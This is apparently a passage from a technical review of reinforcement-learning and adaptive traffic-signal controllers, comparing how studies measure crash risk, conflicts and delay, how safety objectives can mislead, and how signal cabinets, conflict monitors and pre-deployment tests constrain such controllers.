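In this test, a collision counts as serious if a vehicle stays stuck for more than 30 seconds, so a fast side impact after which both cars rolled free would count as minor. The test includes no pedestrians. The reward subtracts 1 point for each serious collision and adds 0.01 for each vehicle that passes a junction, so 100 extra vehicles offset one serious collision.

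Average distance travelled also rose more than fourfold, partly because the simulation removes badly stuck vehicles and more vehicles kept running under the trained controller. Preventing crashes improves traffic flow when they cause much of the congestion, but real junctions have far too few crashes for this to be a strong argument for such controllers.

### Rear-end conflicts in British Columbia

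At the University of British Columbia, Essa and his supervisor Tarek Sayed trained a controller solely to minimise predicted rear-end conflicts. At each step it either extends the current green or switches to another phase. They compared it with an actuated signal in simulations of two real junctions, which handle 29,600 and 25,200 vehicles between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m.

| Change compared with actuated control | First junction | Second junction |
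|---|---|---|
| Rear-end conflicts | −49% | −37% |
| Total delay | −12% | −23% |
| Number of stops | −47% | −27% |
| Longest queue | −23% | −17% |

The controller did not keep the signals permanently red, even though its reward had no term for delay, because Essa's formulas predict more conflicts as queues grow. The reward therefore largely favors low delay, so the gains are little evidence about crashes that cutting delay does not help prevent, such as those between turning drivers and pedestrians. Essa lists other conflict types, other road users and the conversion of conflicts into crashes as future work.

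A later version replaced the conflict count with crash risk from extreme value theory. Researchers trained it over 500 simulation runs and tested it with traffic filmed at two junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, in 2012. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports how many signal cycles had any estimated crash risk:

| Controller | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Actuated signal | 103 | 139 |
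| Learner rewarded for low crash risk | 18 | 22 |
| Learner rewarded for a low return level | 13 | 29 |

The reward based on the return level did better than the one based on crash risk at one junction and worse at the other. It cut travel time by 7%, compared with 16% for the crash-risk reward. With half of the vehicles connected, crash risk fell by 43 to 45%.

The researchers used the same type of model to define the reward and to evaluate safety. If the model does not account for some danger, the controller may have increased that danger without the test detecting it. A fairer test would score the finished controller with a different measure, or with conflicts that the model never predicted.

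*Advancing intersection safety with adaptive traffic signal control* (Reyad, 2025) extended this work to a controller that optimises crash risk and mobility together, and then to a corridor of three junctions. It reports large safety gains on the corridor, with mobility at least as good as before. Essa had listed coordination between neighbouring signals as one of the gaps.

### Crash records and delay-only learners

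A safety score can also be based on predicted crashes instead of conflicts. Gong, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2020) used a model that predicts crashes in real time in *Multi-Objective reinforcement learning approach for improving safety at intersections*. They trained a controller to improve both efficiency and safety at a simulated junction, built from real traffic data from Florida's transport department and Seminole County. It did better on both than the timing in use on the street.

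They also extracted simple rules from the learned behaviour, which an engineer could program into an ordinary signal. This seems useful because a city could check the rules before using them.

Gong's learner keeps separate estimates of future delay and future risk and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. Du and colleagues tried a weighted sum at their invented junction and got 7.3 collisions per run with a delay of 25.47, hardly different from fixed timing. An invented junction has no crash history, so this result is probably stronger evidence against the weighted sum than against Gong's crash model. Du and colleagues point out that few roads have crash data detailed enough to build such a model.

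In *Exploring the Impact of Traffic Signal Control and Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Karbasi, Yang and Razavi (2024) trained a signal controller to minimise waiting time at a junction simulated in SUMO, with a 50 km/h limit and light traffic of 800 vehicles an hour. The reward did not include safety, but they counted conflicts afterwards. Rear-end and crossing conflicts fell substantially when the learned signal worked alongside connected automated cars.

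The controllers had different phases to choose from, which may explain the apparent inconsistency with SafeLight's 24.5 collisions. Karbasi and colleagues gave left turns their own phase. A delay-only learner that cannot select a permitted left turn has much less opportunity to cause harm, which supports removing dangerous phases before training.

### Pricing crashes and delay together

Researchers at the University of Melbourne put crashes and delay into the same currency. Chan, Nassir and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive crash risk reduction through a real-time cost-based safety prediction model (RECOSAM)*, calculate the cost of each near miss between two vehicles as

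cost = P(crash) × P(serious) × price

P(crash) depends on the time to collision, T, in seconds:

P(crash) = e^(−T/0.5)

P(serious) is the chance that a crash at a given angle and velocity change kills or seriously injures a driver. The prices are official Australian values, from $10,338 for vehicle damage to $7.8 million for a death in an urban area. Delay costs $36.30 per vehicle-hour, so at these prices one death equals about 215,000 vehicle-hours of delay.

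In practice the rate is very different, because the price also depends on P(serious). The price of a death applies only when P(serious) is at least 98%, and below 20% the price is that of vehicle damage. For a near miss with 1.5 seconds to collision and a 15% chance of serious harm if the cars had hit, P(crash) is 5% and the cost is 0.05 × 0.15 × $10,338, or about $77. With the official price of a serious injury, $507,553, it would be about $3,800. The method in effect counts severity twice, and so assigns very low costs to moderately dangerous crashes.

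P(crash), by contrast, is too high. Chan and colleagues derived it from drivers' reaction times instead of fitting it to crashes, and its 5% chance of a crash for every near miss at 1.5 seconds is far higher than real conflict counts suggest. With a delay-only learner, the simulated junction had a safety cost of $1,376 an hour. At twelve hours a day, that is $6 million a year, or most of the price of a death, which would make the junction exceptionally dangerous. Chan and colleagues say further research must establish whether the safety and delay costs are comparable.

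Researchers trained two learning controllers in Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator, on a model of the Elgin–Rathdowne junction in Melbourne. One minimised delay, and the other minimised delay plus predicted safety cost.

| Cost per simulated hour | Delay-only learner | Learner with safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | $1,376 | $1,356 |
| Delay | $966 | $1,024 |
| Total | $2,342 | $2,380 |

The second learner reduced safety costs by $19 but increased delay costs by $58. The delay-only learner therefore had a better combined score, even though only the second learner was trained on that score. Chan and colleagues cite the limited choice of timings, but both learners had the same ten. Imperfect learning or errors in the safety predictions are more likely causes, and the 1.4% difference could also be noise. All ten timings included a permitted phase followed by only five seconds of protected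 turning, so neither learner could fully protect the turns.

A third learner treated every near miss as a certain crash. Safety costs then far outweighed delay costs, average queues more than doubled and travel time rose by 83%. Chan and colleagues take this as a reason to include the likelihood of a crash. It also shows how much one assumption in a weighted sum can change the result.

### Ranking pedestrian safety first

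The same group dropped the weighted sum a year later. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Step Adaptive Traffic Control (MOMSATC)*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single reward makes it hard to see how much priority safety gets. Their controller, which does not use reinforcement learning, has a neural network predict the results of more than 260,000 possible timings before each cycle and then narrows down the timings.

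1. It finds the timing with the lowest predicted risk to pedestrians and keeps every timing whose risk is at most 50% higher.
2. Among those, it finds the lowest risk to people in vehicles and again keeps everything within 50%.
3. It picks the timing with the least total delay, counting each pedestrian and each vehicle once.

This is a lexicographic order with generous slack. The risks come from a cost formula like the 2025 one, extended to pedestrians. For a 46-year-old pedestrian hit by a car, the formula gives an 11% chance of death or serious injury at 30 km/h and 37% at 50 km/h. If the 2025 price bands carry over, as they seem to, the cost of a collision at 50 km/h is the price of a minor injury multiplied by the 37% risk. The price of a death would apply only above about 107 km/h.

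Chan and colleagues tested the controller in Vissim, simulating 20 rush hours at a four-way junction in Melbourne. The table compares it with an actuated signal and a learning controller that considers only delay. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The delays per person are total delay divided by the 1,376 pedestrians and 2,715 vehicles in the simulated demand.

| Measure | Actuated signal | Safety ranked first | Delay-only learner |
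|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian safety cost | $8,029 ± 6,596 | $4,300 ± 4,339 | $9,683 ± 4,653 |
| Vehicle safety cost | $8,703 ± 8,884 | $4,526 ± 6,515 | $69,728 ± 110,236 |
| Delay per pedestrian | 54 s | 68 s | 48 s |
| Delay per vehicle | 29 s | 31 s | 26 s |

Safety costs fell by nearly half, but the intervals are so wide that chance could easily produce differences of this size. The delay-only learner's vehicle cost was eight times that of the actuated signal, but the interval for that cost includes zero, and the high figure probably reflects a few extreme events. The delay estimates are much more certain.

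The prediction model is also weak. Given one risky cycle and one acceptable cycle, it correctly identifies the risky one 58% of the time for pedestrians and 59% for vehicles, compared with 50% for guessing. Chan and colleagues chose the 50% slack to compensate for such errors. They consider the model good enough to exclude clearly unsafe timings, which is optimistic given its accuracy.

Pedestrians bear most of the extra delay, about 14 seconds each compared with 3 for each vehicle. The controller gives pedestrian safety top priority, but nothing in its design prevents it from achieving that safety by making pedestrians wait longer.

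### Shorter waits for pedestrians

Other researchers have designed controllers that take pedestrians' time into account. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one controller for eight signals along a 750-metre street on a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina. They used Wi-Fi records to estimate pedestrian traffic at 2,223 people an hour, compared with 202 vehicles.

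The penalty in the controller's reward grows exponentially with queues and with the longest wait, so the controller cannot score well by keeping the average wait low while a few people wait very long. In SUMO simulations with twice the recorded traffic, the controller cut the average pedestrian wait from 6 seconds to 2 and the average vehicle wait from 43 seconds to 21, compared with fixed timing.

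Poudel and colleagues use a reward that measures only waiting. They also count conflicts at crossings without signals, which average up to 28 in heavy traffic, to support the case for signals. Otherwise, they rely on preset phases to keep people and cars apart.

*DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses software to choose the crossings. On the same street, one learner proposes where to put crossings and how wide to make them, and another times the signals. The resulting design has four mid-block crossings instead of seven, yet people reach their nearest crossing 23% sooner. Waits fell by 79% for pedestrians and 65% for vehicles relative to fixed timing.

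Moving a crossing changes the street itself, which the Safe System ranking generally places above retiming a signal. *DeCoR* also opens with the number of pedestrians killed in the United States, but its design reward includes only arrival time and the number of crossings. Under this reward, an extra crossing is worth adding if it shortens the average arrival time by two units, presumably seconds, regardless of its effect on safety. At the street's main junction, drivers may always turn right, even while people cross in front of them. Shorter waits probably make people less likely to cross on red, but neither study tests this.

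### Hard limits and language models

Several researchers have recently added language models to signal control, usually leaving a more predictable system in charge of the lights. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) places a language model above a conventional controller to help the controller deal with unforeseen incidents. The paper criticises earlier systems in which a language model controlled the signal directly, because an unreliable decision at a junction could cause a crash.

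In *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026), a neural network forecasts traffic and a controller proposes an action. A language model checks whether the action is reasonable, may recommend another, and explains its recommendation in plain words. A safety filter then determines the final action. If the language model recommends a green longer than the maximum, the filter shortens it to the maximum. Other constraints protect emergency vehicles and pedestrians who are crossing.

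A filter on a learned controller protects only against the dangers its rules cover. A maximum green time keeps a signal within normal practice, but it does not prevent a permitted turn across traffic moving at 70 km/h.

### A safety rule on the streets of Doha

The best evidence from real streets comes from a non-learning system, Doha's adaptive signals, which control more than 450 junctions. *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations* (Nader Nezhad and Mohammed, 2026) found that red-light running and conflicts were disproportionately common at quiet times, in the phase that gives green to straight-on traffic from opposite directions at once.

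The programme's rule skips a signal phase when traffic is light, typically from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., and gives each direction its own green. It also adds three to four seconds of all-red on critical approaches. The programme covered 133 junctions, of which 98 skip phases only at quiet times, 19 skip them permanently and 16 proved unsuitable. The changes needed no new equipment on the street.

Drivers entered on red 18% less often at the treated junctions, while the rate at comparison sites stayed about the same. Conflicts fell by 15 to 20% and severe conflicts by more than 25%. Rear-end conflicts did not increase. Average delay rose by only 3 to 5%, because the rule applies mostly when the roads are nearly empty.

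"Severe" here means less than one second from a collision, regardless of speed. The evaluation has no injury figures, and effects on pedestrians and cyclists have yet to be studied. The separate greens and the longer all-red were introduced together, so it is unclear which helped. Still, the modest figures from Doha are more persuasive than much larger ones from a simulator because they come from real drivers, some of whom run red lights.

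The 2025 Melbourne model led to nearly the opposite recommendation for quiet periods. When Chan and colleagues had it minimize safety cost, it chose short greens with permitted turns in light traffic and protected the turns only as traffic grew. Few cars produce few conflicts in a simulation, but on a real street at night, the few drivers may be the ones who speed or ignore the lights.

### How the tests compare

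| Study | What it tries to reduce | Crash types | Mathematical form | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Collisions | Between vehicles, mainly on left turns | Filter, loss term or reward term | SUMO |
| Nuthakki | Collisions | Vehicles with each other or with objects | Weighted reward | Game engine |
| Essa | Conflicts | Rear-end | Reward for safety alone | Simulation |
| Reyad | Crash risk estimated from conflicts | Between vehicles | Reward for safety, alone or with mobility | Simulation |
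| Gong and colleagues | Predicted crashes | Crashes at the junction | Weighted sum of two estimates | Simulation |
| Karbasi and colleagues | Waiting, with conflicts counted afterwards | Rear-end and crossing | Reward for low waiting time | SUMO |
| Chan and colleagues, 2025 | Cost of injuries, estimated from conflicts | Between vehicles | Weighted sum in dollars | Vissim |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Cost of injuries, estimated from conflicts | Pedestrians, then vehicles | Order with 50% slack | Vissim |
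| Poudel and colleagues, 2025 | Waiting | None | Reward within preset phases | SUMO |
| Poudel and colleagues, 2026 | Waiting and time to reach a crossing | None | Reward within preset phases | SUMO |
| Nader Nezhad and Mohammed | Conflicts and red-light running | Crossing, oncoming and rear-end | Fixed rule | Streets of Doha |

No study in the table used recorded deaths or serious injuries as its target, and only the two Melbourne studies estimate injuries. Whether improving safety adds delay seems to depend largely on the crash types considered. Essa counted rear-end conflicts and found that safety and delay both improved. The 2026 Melbourne controller and the Doha rule also deal with people or vehicles whose paths cross, and both added delay.

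The 2026 Melbourne controller comes closest to the Kuwaiti specification in its measures and how it ranks them. It uses the right definition of serious injury, includes pedestrians and ranks delay last. But it can choose permitted turns, and a pedestrian-only phase is optional. Its four phases can each last up to 40 seconds, so a cycle can reach 160 seconds, which exceeds the specification's limit of 120.

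SafeLight's filter comes closer to Vision Zero on left turns because it blocks unsafe ones outright, although its rules allow much faster oncoming traffic than Tingvall and Haworth would. The Doha rule comes closest on clearance times and on quiet nights, and it is the only one that has been tested with real drivers.

Only Nuthakki's controller could change speed limits, between 20 and 35 mph, as well as green times, and most of its improvement came from signal timing. The other controllers take drivers' speeds as given. An engineer could put the Melbourne ranking inside a filter that removes permitted turns and enforces the crossing and clearance times, on roads rebuilt to keep speeds down. None of these studies tested that combination.

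## How a safety objective goes wrong

Training a controller to maximise a safety score favours whatever raises the score most easily, which may do little to protect people.

### Fewer conflicts, worse crashes

Most conflicts at a signal are rear-end conflicts in the queue, so almost any controller that shortens the queue will reduce the total. With ordinary drivers and no automated cars, the signal that Karbasi and colleagues trained to cut waiting had 817 conflicts, 71% fewer than the 2,835 under a fixed 90-second plan. Rear-end conflicts fell from 2,582 to 592, but crossing conflicts fell only from 253 to 225.

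Severity scores give a rough estimate of how much this improves safety. Suppose each rear-end conflict could have become a crash into a stationary car at 30 km/h, with a 0.1% chance of death or serious injury, and each crossing conflict could have become a right-angle crash at 50 km/h, the speed limit there, with a 3% chance. The weighted total then falls from 10.2 to 7.3 (28%), and the average conflict is two and a half times as severe as before.

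That is still an improvement, but harm can increase if traffic that flows more freely also moves faster. Suppose a controller halves the number of conflicts between cars and pedestrians, but the cars involved now travel at 50 km/h instead of 30. The severity score rises from 18% to 50%, so the expected number of deaths and serious injuries rises by 39%.

Some reward functions directly encourage higher speeds, as in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*. Under one pattern of demand, retraining raised the average speed across the network from 4.9 to 8.7 metres per second. The average includes queued cars, so moving cars may have gone no faster, but the paper reports no safety measure that would settle the question.

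A measure can also improve because its definition changes. Karbasi and colleagues counted a conflict between human drivers when the time to collision was 1.5 seconds or less, but used 0.5 seconds for automated cars. When all the cars were automated, conflicts under the fixed plan fell by more than 96%. Part of that fall must come from the narrower definition. The lower threshold may be reasonable for cars that react faster, but it makes the two totals hard to compare.

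An operator has to split the conflict count by type and record speeds to detect these problems. If the total falls while crossing and pedestrian conflicts stay level, the signal is mostly clearing queues. Weighting conflicts by severity removes much of the incentive to lower the total this way, and a second measure not used in training provides a check. Serious conflicts are rare, however, so it can take weeks to tell a real increase from chance.

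### Pedestrians who stop waiting

Signal timing affects whether people obey the signal. Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating jaywalking behaviour in adaptive traffic signal control*, built this into a simulation of a junction in Melbourne. Half of their pedestrians always wait for green, and about 14% cross at once whatever the light. The other 36% wait at first, but may go when they are impatient enough and see a gap in the traffic. After a wait of t seconds, their impatience is

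1.92 × (1 − e^(−0.0117t))^7

The model multiplies a person's impatience by the chance that they accept a gap in traffic, which is 6% for a two-second gap and 75% for a gap of five seconds or more. Impatience is about 0.02 after one minute of waiting and 0.27 after two, so the second minute makes a person roughly 17 times as ready to step into the same gap.

The three groups come from a 2013 study by Li, in which pedestrians were willing to wait 48 seconds on average. Chan and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Guo, in which half of pedestrians still obeyed the signal after 50 seconds. *A Geographical and Temporal Risk Evaluation Method for Red-Light Violations by Pedestrians*, a study of Suzhou in China, cites Tiwari's finding in India that the risk of a violation rises significantly towards the end of the red light.

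*Decision-making processes underlying pedestrian behaviours at signalised crossing* (2018), based on observations in France and Japan, concludes that people do not seem to plan to cross on red, but arrive, wait, and go if the wait is too long. Their waiting times followed an exponential curve, as they would if people had the same chance of leaving in each second. This is some evidence against the steeply rising impatience in the Melbourne model. Even with a constant chance, a longer red leads to more violations because it gives people more seconds in which to go.

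Pedestrians' waiting time therefore affects safety, which is a problem for the Kuwaiti specification. Its shortest cycle is 112 seconds when people ask to cross both roads. If pedestrians can set off only during a seven-second window, they wait 49 seconds on average, about as long as Li's pedestrians were willing to wait. A longer all-red period protects those who wait but makes others more likely to cross early. As with delays to ambulances, either choice can cause harm, so the estimate of risk should include the pedestrian's wait.

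A refuge in the middle of the arterial may not solve the problem. Chan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Guo that found significantly more violations on the second stage of two-stage crossings, particularly where the total wait was long. Other studies they cite found fewer violations at crossings with refuges.

Chan and colleagues ran each controller through 500 simulated rush hours, each with 1,376 pedestrians and 2,715 vehicles. The table gives hourly averages. The safety costs are estimates from near misses, made with the group's 2025 method.

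| Controller | Crossings on red | Wait per pedestrian | Pedestrian safety cost | Vehicle safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuated, all pedestrians obey | 0 | 54 s | $128 | $10,051 |
| Actuated | 194 | 42 s | $482 | $9,993 |
| Learner rewarded for low delay | 85 | 28 s | $629 | $12,987 |
| Learner rewarded for low delay and few red crossings | 78 | 27 s | $421 | $29,807 |
| Learner rewarded for few red crossings | 73 | 26 s | $690 | $31,506 |
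| Different algorithm, rewarded for low delay and few red crossings | 53 | 17 s | $921 | $54,277 |

The learner rewarded only for low delay cut red crossings by 56%, almost as much as the learners penalized directly for those crossings. Its reward counts a second of waiting equally for a pedestrian and a vehicle, which seems to achieve most of what the penalty was meant to do.

The controller in the last row had the fewest people crossing on red and the shortest pedestrian waits, and it cut vehicle delay by 55% relative to the actuated signal. It looks best by these usual measures, but the pedestrian safety cost rose by 91% and the vehicle safety cost by 443%. Chan and colleagues attribute such results to heavy use of permitted turns, which endangered people crossing on green.

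A few events strongly affect these costs. The spread of vehicle costs in the last row matches what would result if two of the 500 runs each contained one near miss priced as a death, at $7.8 million. Without those two runs, vehicle costs would increase by about 130%. In the fourth row, vehicle costs seem to triple because of a single such run, and without it they would increase by about 40%.

Cameras can show an operator how many people cross on red and how long they had waited. If violations cluster late in the red, shorter cycles or an extra pedestrian phase should help. At rush hour, the controller in the fourth row often followed a vehicle phase with a pedestrian-only phase. Countdown timers cut violations by about 11% in an Irish study that Chan and colleagues cite. None of these measures affects people who cross as soon as they arrive, so their safety still depends on slow traffic.

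### Simulated drivers who never crash

Karbasi and colleagues modelled human drivers with the Krauss model, a common choice in SUMO. Every second, each driver calculates the highest speed that would still let them stop behind the car in front:

v = v₁ + (g − v₁t) / ((v₁ + v₂)/(2b) + t)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car in front, v₂ is the driver's own speed, g is the gap, t is the reaction time and b is the hardest possible braking. Suppose a driver at 14 metres per second is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 6 metres per second, reacts in one second and can brake at 4.5 metres per second squared. The safe speed is 10.3 metres per second, so the driver slows to that within a second.

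The model then adds a random error to represent human imperfection, but the error can only reduce the speed. A simulated driver may therefore go slower than necessary, but never faster than is safe. Real drivers also make the mistake of going too fast, which can cause crashes.

Such a simulation therefore either leaves risk out, as in the Leeds predictions of zero crashes, or includes it because the programmers add it by hand, as Du and colleagues did with their reckless drivers. Their "stress test" produces far more collisions than any real record would contain. It is useful for comparing left-turn rules, but the percentages apply only to the kind of misbehaviour the programmer chose. If half of the serious crashes at a real junction come from permitted turns and half from drivers who run red lights, a filter that prevents 94% of the turning crashes and none of the red-light crashes would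 cut the total by 47%.

Simulating only pedestrians who obey the signal also distorts the results. In the Melbourne simulation, the pedestrian safety cost of the actuated signal was nearly four times as high once some people crossed on red. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of preparing a learned signal for conditions that differ from its training, but the "real" streets in its tests are also simulated and have no pedestrians.

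Before any street trial, an engineer can test a simulator by setting the all-red time to zero. If the estimated risk hardly changes, the simulated drivers are too obedient to use for judging clearance times. Drivers modelled on real traffic are better for this, and engineers can add several kinds of violation at rates taken from local video. The most dangerous violations are too rare to measure from a few days of video, so it makes sense to compare controllers under a range of assumed rates and to distrust any ranking that changes with them.

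### Risk that moves elsewhere

A reward covers only the streets and people that someone has decided to measure, and training can raise the reward by moving danger to other streets and people. Suppose 500 drivers a day use a residential street that 1,000 people a day cross on foot. If safer but slower timing on an arterial leads another 1,000 drivers a day to cut through that street, exposure there, measured as daily drivers multiplied by daily pedestrians, triples from 500,000 to 1.5 million.

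If those drivers travel at 40 km/h, the severity score is 32%, so exposure multiplied by severity rises by 320,000. The conflict between 600 pedestrians and 2,500 right-turning drivers in the earlier example came to about 182,000 on the same measure, so removing it completely would not offset the increase from the diverted traffic.

Harm can also move between people at the same junction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) found a mild shift of this kind in delay. Under one pattern of demand, drivers on two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour waited slightly longer with reinforcement learning control than with actuated control, although most other drivers waited less. If 60 drivers each lose 30 seconds and 1,500 others each save two, total delay still falls by 1,200 seconds. A reward based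 on total risk would allow the same kind of transfer, for example from many people in cars to a few on bicycles.

Poor detection makes a controller more likely to shift risk from one group of road users to another. If sensors detect 90% of cars but only 50% of cyclists, a controller that minimises measured risk will add up to 1.8 units of risk for cyclists to remove one unit for drivers. Pedestrians may be left out altogether. Chen and colleagues cite a survey of 160 papers on learned signals, only one of which considered pedestrians.

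An operator can look for displaced risk by counting traffic on nearby streets and reporting conflicts separately for each junction and each group of road users. Side streets rarely have detectors, so someone has to pay for the counting. Injury records take much longer to show a change, because a neighbourhood that averages four serious injuries a year will have five or more in over a third of years by chance alone. Separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers would stop the controller from offsetting one group's risk against another's.

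### Unfamiliar traffic and faulty sensors

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) defines robustness as performance that stays stable and efficient, and signal decisions that stay safe, when demand shifts, incidents happen or sensors fail. Recent tests have mostly measured efficiency.

Kwesiga and colleagues trained one controller on a single pattern of demand and another on three patterns. On the pattern used to train both, the controllers cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, compared with actuated control. On a very different pattern, eastbound drivers going straight on or turning left waited longer under the first controller than under actuated control. The second controller still did better than actuated control for most movements. The comparison was demanding because an engineer's program had optimised the actuated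 signal for each pattern in advance. Training on three patterns took about 1,250 simulated hours, compared with 500 for one.

*Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* uses a second program to search for the mixes of traffic that cause the most waiting. Retraining nine signals on those mixes cut the average queue under the worst pattern from 105 vehicles to 51. On a pattern that neither the original nor the retrained signals had trained on, the queue fell by 42%. Queues shrank under every pattern, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

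Faulty detection also increases delay. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes a test in which detectors on 30% of lanes missed some vehicles. When the share of missed vehicles rose from 10% to 50%, average delay under a controller that relies on queue counts rose 14%, from 193.5 to 220.5 seconds.

Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 remedies in 33 settings, including noisy sensors, dead detectors, rain and snow. The most damaging change was a lag of 20 to 60 seconds between the controller's command and the lights changing. Remedies for that lag worked on all the road networks they tried. For the other problems, a remedy that helped in one place could do harm in another, and sometimes every remedy made the controller perform worse than it did with none.

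The methods that worked best generally estimated the missing information. *MDRC* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs lost sensor data before passing it to the controller. Its developers tested it on an hour of real roadside measurements with half of the detector channels disabled, and connected it to a commercial signal controller, which shows that the idea is feasible as a prototype. Reconstruction works for estimating queues, where an error of two or three cars matters little, but it can't establish whether a particular cyclist is still in the junction.

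A fault can endanger people as well as lengthen queues. At the Kuwaiti junction, a broken push button could leave a pedestrian with the 15-second minimum green instead of the 35 seconds needed to cross the arterial. The safest response is to assume that someone is waiting and provide the full crossing time in every cycle. This delays drivers, and it works only if the operator knows about the fault. A button that sends no requests all day is easy to notice, but the data from a camera that misses half of the cyclists after dark looks like data from a working camera on a quiet street. Checking the camera requires a second sensor or a person counting cyclists.

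Unfamiliar demand is easier to spot. An operator can compare current flows with those used in training and switch back to an actuated plan when the difference is too large. Someone has to choose that threshold. Total flow is a poor measure of the difference because the controller can fail when turning patterns change, even if the number of cars stays the same.

### Filters that correct too much or too little

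Du and colleagues warn that frequent corrections by a safety filter can make training fluctuate and keep it from converging. The problem arises when the filter replaces the learner's action with another, but the learner is updated as if its own action had produced the result.

Suppose a permitted turn causes a delay of 20 seconds and the protected turn that replaces it causes 26. If the filter replaces three out of four permitted turns, the learner will estimate the delay from choosing a permitted turn at 24.5 seconds. When oncoming traffic thins out and the filter replaces only one in ten, the average delay from the same choice falls to 20.6 seconds. The learner has to keep updating its estimate as the filter's behaviour changes. In Du and colleagues' tests, the filter intervened only occasionally and training settled quickly.

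One remedy is to remove forbidden actions before the learner chooses. Kwesiga and colleagues did this by scoring every phase that would break the signal's rules so low that the controller would not select it. Restrictions added after training can also be fairly harmless. Al Rafi and colleagues forbade about 43% of phase changes in some tests, and the increase in travel time was among the smallest in their benchmark. However, those rules concerned the order of phases, and a filter that often blocks a turn drivers need could increase travel time more.

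A filter can also miss dangerous situations. Besides the vehicles caught inside the junction when the lights changed, Du and colleagues found collisions in which a driver turned left on a permitted green while an oncoming driver entered on yellow. Suppose the turning driver has waited in the middle of the junction and needs 3.5 seconds to clear it. An oncoming car 40 metres away at 50 km/h arrives in 2.9 seconds, just inside a three-second yellow. Only a protected turn removes this conflict. A longer all-red would not help, because it starts only after the yellow has ended.

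Operators can log every correction the filter makes. A rising share of corrections suggests that traffic has changed or that the controller has learned to keep choosing actions the filter doesn't allow. The log cannot reveal dangers that the filter's rules don't cover, so operators also need to record how many seconds after a light change each conflict occurs. A cluster in the first few seconds would suggest a problem with the clearance times or permitted turns, even if the filter had made no corrections.

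## Approving a controller, testing it on the street and answering for it

A learned controller sends requests to an ordinary signal controller in a roadside cabinet, which switches the lamps and determines whether and when to carry out each request. If the software at the Kuwaiti junction sent a request to end a green after 9 seconds, the signal controller would hold the green for the minimum time in the specification above, then run the full yellow and all-red before the next green. The learned software cannot shorten these times because an engineer has entered them in a separate program.

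### Timers and the conflict monitor

American rules restrict a learning controller's choice of clearance times even more than a safety filter would. Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals* does not allow the length of a yellow to vary from one cycle to the next within a timing plan. It also bars the signal from shortening or skipping a planned all-red, though the signal may extend one when it detects a driver who seems about to run the light. Florida DOT training material gives limits under an older federal manual of 3 to 6 seconds for the yellow and at most 6 seconds for the all-red. Chen and colleagues mention a research controller that included yellow intervals among its choices. Wisconsin could not use that controller if it changed their length from cycle to cycle.

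The last safeguard is a separate piece of hardware called a conflict monitor. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it checks the signals drivers are shown rather than the software's commands. A plug-in card specifies which greens may be on together. If two conflicting greens are both on for about half a second, the monitor overrides the controller and makes the lights flash. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in that time. Many newer monitors also react when a signal has no lamp lit or when a yellow lasts less than about 2.7 seconds.

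The monitor needs its own test. Technicians in Washington State connect it to a device that simulates power failures and conflicting greens, following a method published by WSDOT (2024), the state's transport department. They replace the junction's own card with a laboratory card during the test and put the original back afterwards. The test therefore shows that the monitor works, but someone still has to check that the junction's card lists the right conflicts.

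Caltrans' *Flashing Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires every signal in California to have a conflict monitor and an independent flasher, and the flashing must continue even if someone removes the controller. During flashing, nearly all green lights go dark. Normally the main road flashes yellow and the side road flashes red, or every approach flashes red. Drivers must treat a flashing red as a stop sign. In Texas, a malfunction should always produce red on all approaches, according to TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual*.

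Flashing is safer than conflicting greens, but it does not meet the Vision Zero standard. The monitor can start it at any moment, as FDOT also notes, so a driver 20 metres from the stop line can see the signal change from green to flashing red with no yellow in between. Pedestrian signals go dark, and people on foot have to judge for themselves when to cross eight lanes.

| Danger at the junction | What the cabinet does about it |
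|---|---|
| Crossing roads both have green | The monitor starts flashing within about half a second |
| The software asks for a very short green | The controller holds the green for its minimum time |
| A slow walker needs longer to cross | The controller gives only the time an engineer entered |
| Drivers turn left through fast oncoming traffic | Nothing, if the card lists the two greens as compatible |
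| A driver runs the red at 80 km/h | Nothing beyond the all-red |

The signal cabinet stops a badly trained controller from giving two crossing roads a green light for more than a moment. It does little to prevent the crashes that most concern Vision Zero, because most of them happen while the signal is working as designed.

The monitor also limits what an attacker can do. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) describes how American researchers studying a network of 100 traffic lights showed that they could freeze the lights or change their timing. A working monitor would stop an attacker from producing conflicting greens, but not from shortening a crossing time to the lowest value the cabinet accepts.

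### Tests without traffic

An engineer can test the software before it controls real traffic. One test connects it to a real cabinet in a workshop and feeds it simulated traffic data, including faults such as dead detectors and impossible counts. In another, the software receives live data from the junction and records what it would have done while the old plan keeps running. The engineer can then count how often the cabinet would have overridden the software, and look closely at the software's choices on quiet nights.

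This second test can reveal bad decisions but cannot measure crashes or delay. After the first decision on which the two systems differ, the queues and the behaviour of everyone in them would have been different too.

Engineers also want to know why the controller does what it does. Chen and colleagues describe work that trains a decision tree to imitate a learned policy, so that a person can read the tree as a list of rules. But even if the tree agrees with the policy in 98% of cases, the other 2% may include the unusual ones in which people get hurt. Running the tree on the street instead of the learned policy would avoid this problem but would add some delay.

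### How large a trial would have to be
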